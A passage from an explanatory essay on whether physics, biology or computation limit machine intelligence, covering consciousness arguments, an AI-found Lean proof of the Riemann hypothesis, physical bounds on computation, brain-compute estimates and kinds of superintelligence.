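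They answer that much practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine on it. This is a real difficulty for systems that learn only from text, but less of one for a robot that can try things and see what happens. Anders Søgaard, the critic they respond to in their 2023 paper, imagines a machine with a radio and a camera that learns what words refer to. They object that the machine would need a will, which they say nobody can model mathematically. Neither side has shown that learning to act well requires a will in any sense beyond having an objective.

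Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data, and they rightly distrust many tests of this. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that the ability is absent. Open mathematical problems are a better test because they have no existing solutions to leak, and AI systems have now solved many. But mathematics has fixed rules, so these results count more against the prediction about new material than against Landgrebe and Smith's claims about open-ended life.

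### Consciousness is a separate question

The philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth also think biology matters, but their claims are about consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee.

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols to the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that brains have causal powers that programs lack. But he assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, so his argument can't show a limit on what such a system could do.

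Searle often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* includes the reply to this kind of comparison that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether consciousness is more like a storm or addition is an open question. But choosing an action is clearly like addition, because a chess program's move wins or loses the game just as a person's would.

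Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things. One of his reasons, as summarised in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons are involved with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth does not treat his view as a limit on what AI can do, and he told Nautilus that consciousness and intelligence are "very different things".

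Biology would limit intelligence in this way only if some ability required consciousness, and nobody has shown that one does. The psychologists Robert Clark and Larry Squire came fairly close to showing it for people in 1998. They played people a tone, waited briefly, and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. Only those who noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink in time. This may tie one kind of human learning to awareness. But an ability that depends on consciousness in people may not depend on it in a machine. A few lines of code can start a timer at the tone and trigger a blink, and hardly anyone would call that program conscious.

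Present AI systems challenge the view that intelligence requires consciousness and consciousness requires living tissue. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that these systems outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge. Either they do those tasks without consciousness, or they are conscious without living tissue. A defender of the biological limit has to look for the essential ability among the tasks that machines still do badly, and then explain why it requires conscious experience.

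Aaronson makes a related point about self-reference. Both Penrose and his opponent Douglas Hofstadter had expected it to decide whether AI could succeed, but developers did not have to build it in. AI systems learned to discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, as a by-product of their general training.

### Can a machine have mathematical insight?

In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Penrose had said computation would fall short in mathematics. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

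This does not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel, which concerns truths that cannot be proved in whatever formal system the machine embodies. A proof written in Lean is a proof within a formal system, and Penrose never denied that a machine with unlimited time could find every theorem of such a system by listing all possible proofs and checking each one.

The result is much stronger evidence against the broader idea that mathematicians succeed because they have an insight that no computation can supply. Listing proofs one by one would not reach one of that length before the stars burned out, so the models had to choose promising steps and abandon bad ones. That part of the work had seemed to require insight, but the models did it on ordinary computer chips.

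Several mathematicians and philosophers think the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis still lacks something. Peter Sarnak of Princeton told Xinhua, in *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), that he would call the hypothesis "verified" rather than proved, because he counts something as a theorem only if people can understand it and explain it in a lecture. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, likewise want a proof to give people insight. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library have full confidence in the proof, though people can barely read it. These complaints are about what people gain from a proof. If nobody understands the argument, human understanding of it can't have produced it.

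A defender of Penrose could say that the models may be recombining ideas that people first reached by non-computable means. Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that a key reason for the models' success is that they have absorbed the entire body of past mathematics, which no person can do. But recombining ideas is itself a computation, and human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors. If mathematical insight were beyond computation, we would expect to find problems that mathematicians keep solving and machines keep failing at. Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, instead reports that models can now solve, from a single request, some problems that she had tried and failed to solve herself.

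## How far is the brain from the limits that physics sets?

Physicists have worked out bounds on the energy and time a computation needs, the space its memory takes up, and the transmission of its signals. These bounds apply to every thinking machine, whatever it is made of. The human brain falls short of all of them by a factor of millions or more, and of two of them by so much that the comparison is nearly meaningless.

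### Energy, time, memory and distance

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release an amount of heat of at least

*kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why. The laws of motion never carry two different starting states to the same final state, so a record of the past can't simply vanish. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever distinguished an old 0 from an old 1 has to go somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin) the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

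Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can change from one state to a clearly different one. A quantum state is a combination of parts that oscillate, and the more energy a part has, the faster it oscillates. In a system with little energy, the parts take a long time to get far enough out of step for the new state to be fully distinguishable from the old. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the change takes at least

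*t* = *h* / 4*E*,

where *h* is Planck's constant and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system can therefore flip between two states at most 4*E*/*h* times a second. If it has to run through a long sequence of different states, as a useful computer does, the maximum is half that, or about 3 × 10³³ changes a second for each joule. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't help, because each part then runs more slowly. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip bits at the maximum rate for the tiny energies they use. But *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a narrow class of quantum states can reach it.

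The bound on memory comes from black holes. Entropy measures how many different internal states an object could be in, and so how much information it could hold. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein imagined someone lowering an object to the edge of a black hole and letting it fall in. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, while the black hole grows and gains entropy of its own. If the object had too much entropy for its size and energy, the black hole's gain would not cover the loss. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. An object that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can therefore hold at most

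2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *ħ* is *h*/2π, *c* is the speed of light, and *E* includes the energy locked up in the object's mass. Other physicists have proposed counterexamples, and Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, finds that they leave out some of the energy. One of them uses a nest of thin metal shells, any of which might hold a single photon. With enough shells, the photon's position seems to carry unlimited information, but the shells need so much metal that the bound still holds.

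No signal can travel faster than light. In the model by Cochrane and colleagues, a signal moving at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, so a computer could be about 2,000 kilometres wide and still send a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

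The table below applies these bounds to a brain that weighs 1.5 kilograms and uses 20 watts. The estimates of the brain's signalling rate and memory come from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second. He also cites an estimate that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits.

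| Quantity | Physical limit for a brain | What the brain does |
|---|---|---|
| Bits erased per second, on 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals |
| Changes of state per second, using all the energy in its mass | 8 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals |
| Bits stored | about 10⁴² | about 10¹⁵ |
| Distance a signal travels in 10 milliseconds | 3,000 kilometres | 10 centimetres |

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

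The limits on changes of state and on storage are so high because they count all the energy in the brain's mass, nearly all of which is locked up in its atoms. Lloyd calculated what a computer could do if it used that energy too. His "ultimate laptop" weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Its energy is *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so by the two-state formula it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory from the entropy of a litre of radiation with that much energy, which comes to about 10³¹ bits, far less than Bekenstein's bound allows.

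Nobody could build this machine. It would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Someone would have to hold this radiation inside a litre and control its exact state while it calculated. The machine would also make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, which releases heat that has to escape through its surface. Lloyd calculated that the machine would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity sets limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's if the machine does many things in parallel, and a billion times lower if it works one step at a time.

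Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second without exploding. This machine would have serious problems too. Reading 10²³ bits in sequence at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years, so it would need an enormous number of parallel channels. But even a machine running at a billionth of a billionth of this rate would perform 10²² operations per second, ten million times the brain's highest estimated rate of synaptic signals.

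### What 20 watts could pay for

The Landauer limit allows a fairer comparison because it can be applied to the brain's actual power use. At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, which is between 7 million and 700 million times the number of synaptic signals. This ratio alone does not show that a perfect machine could do at least 7 million times as much thinking with the same power.

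That conclusion doesn't follow, because a synaptic signal is not a bit erasure. A neuron that adds up thousands of inputs and then either fires or stays silent discards most of the detail in those inputs, so it may erase many bits at once. A computation can also do a lot of work without erasing anything. Suppose a computer finds the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. Multiplying the primes recovers the original number, so the calculation as a whole loses no information, however much arithmetic it took. In 1973 Charles Bennett proved that any computation can run in reversible steps, to which the Landauer limit does not apply. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an older bridge that might be made of steel.

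We can avoid this problem by comparing energies directly. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they register. A single spike in the cortex uses more than a billion times the Landauer limit. Living matter can process information much nearer the limit. When a cell builds a protein from genetic instructions, it uses only about ten times the minimum for each unit it adds. Neurons use more because they have to send signals quickly over long distances and keep them above the noise, which takes far more energy than copying a molecule.

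Present chips are not close to the limit either. Carlsmith calculated that Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip common in 2020, uses about a billion times as much energy for each arithmetic operation as the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. One operation erases many bits, so this somewhat exaggerates the waste. Getting below the limit would require reversible hardware, and nobody has built a large, useful computer of that kind.

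### How much computing would match a brain?

Carlsmith also estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

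His main method starts with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second. The simplest model needs one operation per signal, to add its effect to the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal covers more complicated synapses and some theories of how they learn, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The computer also has to work out when each of 10¹¹ neurons fires. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 100 FLOP/s, and a much more detailed one, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, needs about a million, so the total for all the neurons is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

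These ranges match partly because Carlsmith rounded heavily and chose the ends by judgment, so the match does not strongly confirm them. Some models need far more computation. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that running a network like that for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He suspects that the network uses much more computation than the neuron's real work requires, but notes that neuroscientists have not agreed on how much detail matters.

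Carlsmith then used the Landauer limit as a check. If each operation a computer needs to match the brain corresponds to at least one bit that the brain erases, then matching a brain that runs on 20 watts takes no more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. That assumption could be wrong, because signals and erasures are different things. He was persuaded more by the fact that brain tissue is warm, noisy and wasteful, which makes near-perfect reversible computing unlikely there.

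In 2026 the computing power available was well above most of these estimates. It is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for one brain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January that the world's AI chips were equal to more than 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The largest single site in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), enough for about 1.5 million H100 equivalents at the same wattage. The growth trend gives a similar number, since Epoch AI counted 300,000 at the largest site in June 2025 and finds that the record doubles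 every seven months.

| If one brain needs | One H100 equals | The largest site equals | All AI chips in January 2026 equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 brains | 150 million brains | 1.5 billion brains |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 brain | 1.5 million brains | 15 million brains |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | a hundredth of a brain | 15,000 brains | 150,000 brains |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | a millionth of a brain | 1.5 brains | 15 brains |

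So one site can now do enough arithmetic per second to match a brain, even on an estimate that Carlsmith thought very likely too high. Computing power was still growing quickly. In 2025 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2030 if past trends continued. That is more than the 2026 total in the table.

The table covers only arithmetic, and a brain also needs memory. Ten of the V100 chips in Carlsmith's report could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 chips. Even with enough hardware, someone would still have to find a program that uses it well, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how hard that is.

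### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor, the basic switch in a chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the transistor is at least ten million times faster. Even if a machine needed a thousand switching operations, one after another, to do the work of one neuron firing, it would still be 10,000 times faster than the brain.

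If this is right, a machine could do a year of human thinking in 53 minutes. The number depends on several assumptions:

- A thousand switches in a row are enough to represent what happens to a spike on its way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is generous, because each switch could stand for a separate interaction that changes the spike.
- Deciding whether a neuron should fire takes no longer. They say that nobody knows how many transistors this needs, but they would be surprised if it took much more than a thousand switches in sequence, since brains do most of their work in parallel.
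- The machine has enough transistors to handle all the neurons at once, and the signals between them arrive in time.
- Someone knows what computation to run. A simple version with fixed wiring could not learn, as they acknowledge.

They present 10,000 as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as a forecast about any particular machine. The argument for this bound is fairly strong. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, but accounting for this lowers the answer by less than a factor of ten. Light speed is no obstacle either. A machine 10,000 times faster than a brain would have one microsecond to do what takes a brain 10 milliseconds, and light travels 300 metres in that time. The machine could fill a large building, with plenty of space for cooling.

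They also say that hardware from 2025 would be enough for minds "overwhelmingly faster" than biological ones, but their argument for this is weaker. It is based on how fast transistors switch, but a chip spends much of its time and energy moving numbers to where it uses them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to add two numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, which is roughly 64,000 times as much.

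Suppose an artificial brain made one such fetch for every synaptic signal. At human speed, the fetches would use between 13 kilowatts and 1.3 megawatts, depending on how many signals a brain really sends. At 10,000 times human speed, they would use between 130 megawatts and 13 gigawatts, which is between an eighth of the power at New Carlisle and more than twelve times as much as the site uses. All of that power would turn into heat.

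If a brain sends 10¹⁵ signals per second on 20 watts, it uses 20 femtojoules per signal, exactly what a chip uses for the addition, so arithmetic does not explain the chip's higher energy use. The brain uses no energy to fetch connection strengths from a separate memory, because each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. *Making BREAD* explains that the brain also limits its wiring by packing its fibres in three dimensions and keeping most connections local, with just enough long ones that any two neurons are only a few steps apart. Most chips are nearly flat, so their wires have less room to take short routes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) finds that in CMOS chips, the standard kind of silicon chip, charging the wires can take more energy than switching the transistors, and that efficiency may soon stop improving.

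Designers can make a computer fetch numbers from memory less often by using each number many times once it has been fetched. An AI company does this when it answers many users together with the same model. This lets many minds work side by side, but it doesn't make a single mind 10,000 times faster. To speed up a single mind, engineers would have to put memory and arithmetic in the same place, as synapses do, or spread the model over a very large number of chips. Using many chips brings back delays, because even fast networks take about a microsecond to pass a message between two computers, which is all the time a signal has to cross the fast brain.

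So a 10,000-fold speedup looks physically possible, but 2026 hardware is much better at running many copies of a system than at running one copy extremely fast. Yudkowsky and Soares count copying as a separate advantage, since copies could share what they learn, and it may matter more than speed.

The human brain runs on 20 watts, and the New Carlisle data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. This comparison shows how inefficient present chips are, and the brain shows that matter can do much better. The brain's low power use is therefore not a sign that biology has an advantage machines can't match, though it is sometimes taken as one. How much electricity people can supply to their less efficient machines is a separate question that depends on power stations and money.

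### The ten-nanometre forecast

Physics has already threatened to stop chips from improving. In 2011, when the newest chips had 22-nanometre transistors (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), Scientific American warned that transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers adjust silicon's electrical properties by adding a small amount of another element, such as boron. At a typical concentration, a cube of silicon 10 nanometres wide contains one boron atom on average, but by chance more than a third of such cubes contain none. Transistors that small would therefore differ from one another in ways a designer couldn't control. The article compared this to the random opening of ion channels, which sets off false spikes in very thin axons.

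Chipmakers responded by changing the transistor's shape. A transistor's gate turns the current on and off. In the older design, it lay flat on top of the channel that carries the current. In May 2011, two months before the article appeared, Intel announced a transistor whose channel stood up like a fin, with the gate covering three sides. The gate then controlled the current so well that the channel needed little or no doping, so a stray boron atom mattered much less. In the newest designs, the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one.

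Factories were making "2-nanometre" chips by 2026, but that number is now the name of a generation of chips, not a measurement of the transistor. In "3-nanometre" chips, neighbouring gates are nearly 50 nanometres apart and each gate is more than 10 nanometres long, although some parts, such as the fins, are thinner. The forecast was partly right, because chipmakers have not made ordinary transistors with much shorter gates. They now get more of their improvement from new shapes and tighter packing.

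This shows how physics and ingenuity interact in Russell's formula. When physics limited one design, engineers moved to another. Lloyd had already called Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and expected it to fail at some point. Evolution had a similar problem with thin axons, but it could not replace the ion channel.

### "Nothing physical can be infinite"

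If intelligence depends on computation, it has a limit, because computation does. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the entire universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began. But a superintelligence only has to be much more intelligent than people, and a finite limit can leave plenty of room for that. The speed of light, for example, is finite but 2.5 million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals. Russell heard people argue at conferences that superintelligence is impossible because no physical quantity can be infinite. Their premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a superintelligence doesn't need infinite intelligence.

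The objection works only if the limit is near the human level, and none of the bounds in this section is close to it. They depend on energy, mass, temperature and distance, and the formulas are the same for brains as for any other physical system.

A more careful critic could accept all this but argue that extra computation stops being useful long before a machine reaches any physical limit. Running a program faster does not make it more intelligent. If Russell's glucose-seeking bacterium ran its simple program 10,000 times faster, it would only swim into poison sooner. More speed can also help surprisingly little with tasks that people consider intellectual, such as chess. If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that examines every possibility can look less than three moves further ahead with 10,000 times as much computing power. Better programs gain far more from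 the same increase because they ignore most of the bad moves.

Physical limits leave room for a machine to compute vastly more than a person, but we can't work out from them how much more intelligent it could be. That depends on how well its program turns computation into good choices, and on how much better the best possible choices are than the ones people make.

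## Have machines passed human limits in kind, or only in speed?

A machine that ran a human mind 10,000 times faster would get far more done than any person, but a person could reach all of its thoughts by working for longer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this speed superintelligence and distinguished it from two other kinds. Collective superintelligence is a very large number of individually unremarkable minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. Quality superintelligence is a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Nobody expects a chimpanzee to discover calculus just by thinking faster, and Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence would be as far ahead of people as people are of elephants or chimpanzees.

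Any of these forms of superintelligence would meet Russell's definition, which is about achieving objectives. But someone could accept that machines will be faster and more numerous and still believe that human intelligence is the highest in quality. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others, since a million fast engineers would have plenty of time to design a better kind of mind. They would fail only if no better kind is possible.

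One way to tell a difference in kind from a difference in speed is to ask whether people could have reached the same result with more time, more colleagues and enough paper. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who followed the program's rules and spent a minute on each position would need about 68,000 years to choose the same move, and might never learn why it was good. With enough time, people could therefore produce any result a computer can, but it is much less clear that they could understand it.

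### Copies that pool what they learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, has argued in lectures since 2023 that digital systems have an advantage no brain has, because any number of machines can hold the same weights. Copies of a network can therefore train on different data and then share what they learned.

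Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*. Copy *i* works through its own batch of examples and calculates *g*ᵢ, the direction in which changing the weights would increase its errors fastest. Every copy then moves to

*w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the batches are equal in size, the average of these directions is the direction for all the examples together. Each copy therefore ends up where a single copy would have if it had taken that step after studying everything. Developers already train large models this way, on thousands of chips at once.

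Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring. Two tiny networks might each have one cell that responds to cats and another that responds to dogs, but in opposite positions. Averaging their weights would give two cells that each respond weakly to both animals, so the merged network couldn't tell cats from dogs. The same thing can happen to copies of one network if they learn separately for too long before merging.

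People have to pool their knowledge through language. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated, a person would need about 50,000 years to pass on a trillion weights of 16 bits each. This comparison understates what language can do, because weights contain a lot of redundancy and "that mushroom is poisonous" is more useful than its few bits suggest. But even if only a thousandth of the weights mattered, the transfer would take about 50 years.

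Pooling knowledge is a quantitative advantage, but it can start to look like a qualitative one. A system that has learned both topology and number theory can notice by itself that a problem in one is related to a problem in the other, whereas a topologist and a number theorist would have to talk to each other first.

### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase?

Kevin Kelly would reject ranking minds by quality. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he agrees that machines will think in ways no animal does and solve problems that people can't, but he would call them different rather than smarter. His example of a mind with mixed strengths is a squirrel, which can remember where it buried several thousand acorns.

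Russell's counterexample was the chimpanzee, which probably has better short-term memory than people. The best-known evidence comes from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) flashed numerals at random places on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and rewarded him for touching the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got roughly 80% of trials right and university students about 40%. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) found that people who trained on the task could match or beat him.

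So Russell's example is doubtful, but his argument still holds, because it needs only one ability in which a less intelligent animal beats people, and Kelly's squirrel has one. If "smarter" meant better in every respect, people would not be smarter than squirrels. Russell adds that this would be little comfort to the species that people have already wiped out.

Russell's definition also lets us compare minds with different strengths. We can choose a range of objectives, decide how much each matters, and see which mind achieves more. Kelly has a point here, because two sensible people may weigh the objectives differently and reach opposite verdicts. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, so which of them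 is "smarter" depends on the work. But the disagreement disappears once one mind leads by a wide margin on nearly everything, as a superintelligence would by definition.

Kelly doubts that any mind could do that. He writes that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a general mind will always lose to specialists. This is true when resources are fixed, but with more resources a designer can improve several abilities together, as in the earlier example of two abilities sharing 140 units instead of 100. A general system can also use specialised tools, so a model that can open a chess program can play as well as the program does.

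Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". This reverses Russell's question about atoms and puts the burden of proof on the other side. But an experiment could answer Kelly's question, because a machine that surpassed people at some kind of thinking would show that people were not at the limit there.

### Could people understand anything a machine can?

David Deutsch, the physicist who proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, thinks that nothing can be smarter than people in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program, so a person can calculate anything a computer can. People also create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he thinks this process could reach any kind of explanation.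 If he is right, machines could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using machines.

Deutsch argues that universality often comes from one small change, which is his answer to the objection that it seems too convenient for one species of ape to be able to explain everything. Tally marks need a new stroke for every unit, and Roman numerals run out of symbols for very large numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on position can express any whole number. He thinks human minds crossed a similar threshold and chimpanzee minds didn't.

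This argument doesn't establish that someone who can carry out a program can also understand it. The person who plays Deep Blue's move by hand has the first kind of universality but may have no idea what the program is doing. An explanation could be finite and still be too long and interconnected for anyone to keep enough of it in mind to see why it works. Deutsch could say that this is only a shortage of memory. But if understanding requires a mind to hold the parts together, writing them down does not obviously solve the problem.

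The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some truths are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that a mind can form only certain concepts, and that people may lack the ones needed to explain how a brain produces consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the idea of a prime. Chomsky thinks human limits come from the same source as human abilities, because a brain built to learn some things very easily will be badly suited to learning others.

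McGinn and Chomsky's view that some truths are beyond human understanding fits what we know about other animals, and it would be surprising if evolution had made an exception for humans. But they can't show us a truth that we are unable to understand, so they have to rely on questions that people have long failed to answer. Such failures are weak evidence, since the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years before mathematicians found a proof.

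If McGinn is right, the limit he describes applies to people, and he allows that a different kind of mind might grasp what we can't. Deutsch's view rules out quality superintelligence but sets no limit on speed or memory. A person who could understand a machine's plan, but only after 50,000 years of study, would still lose to the machine. So neither view supports the claim that machines must stop near the human level.

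### Games

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake. The program estimated that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 games. The move helped AlphaGo win, and professionals came to appreciate it.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this kind of learning in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked inside AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, for patterns that guided its play but were missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This is modest support for Deutsch, since people could learn at least some of the patterns that human play had lacked.

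A program can play better than any human on average and still play badly in some positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that when an opponent slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups, KataGo often missed the danger, which a good human player would have seen. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to do this and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

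### The Riemann hypothesis

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had linked. A machine that invented a new type of mathematics would have been good evidence that machines had passed human limits in kind.

AI progressed very quickly in mathematics in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Even then, Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050. A group of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that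 another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The proof is almost entirely computer code, and other people checked it within a day. One independently written checking program accepted all of it in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two separate tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not a subtly different one (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

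People will need much longer to read the proof. Landymore reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge's first figure of over 250,000 was a joke. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would finish in a little over 16 years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

As far as mathematicians could tell in the first weeks, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's method with Deep Blue's. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching an enormous tree of possible arguments, and a model that has read the literature of every field can search more widely than any person. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Of the five, the Riemann proof had steps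 in the most fields (12) and the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%).

The map is rough. Zador is a neuroscientist, software did the sorting, and a proof of 17 million lines can draw on more fields than a short one simply because it is longer. Alpöge himself suspects that most of its length is unnecessary. But the breadth fits what Hinton would expect of a system that has pooled more knowledge than one person can learn.

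A human may also have proved the hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reported in late November that mathematicians were still working through it. If the draft is correct, the problem was within human reach, and Claude's advantage was speed and breadth.

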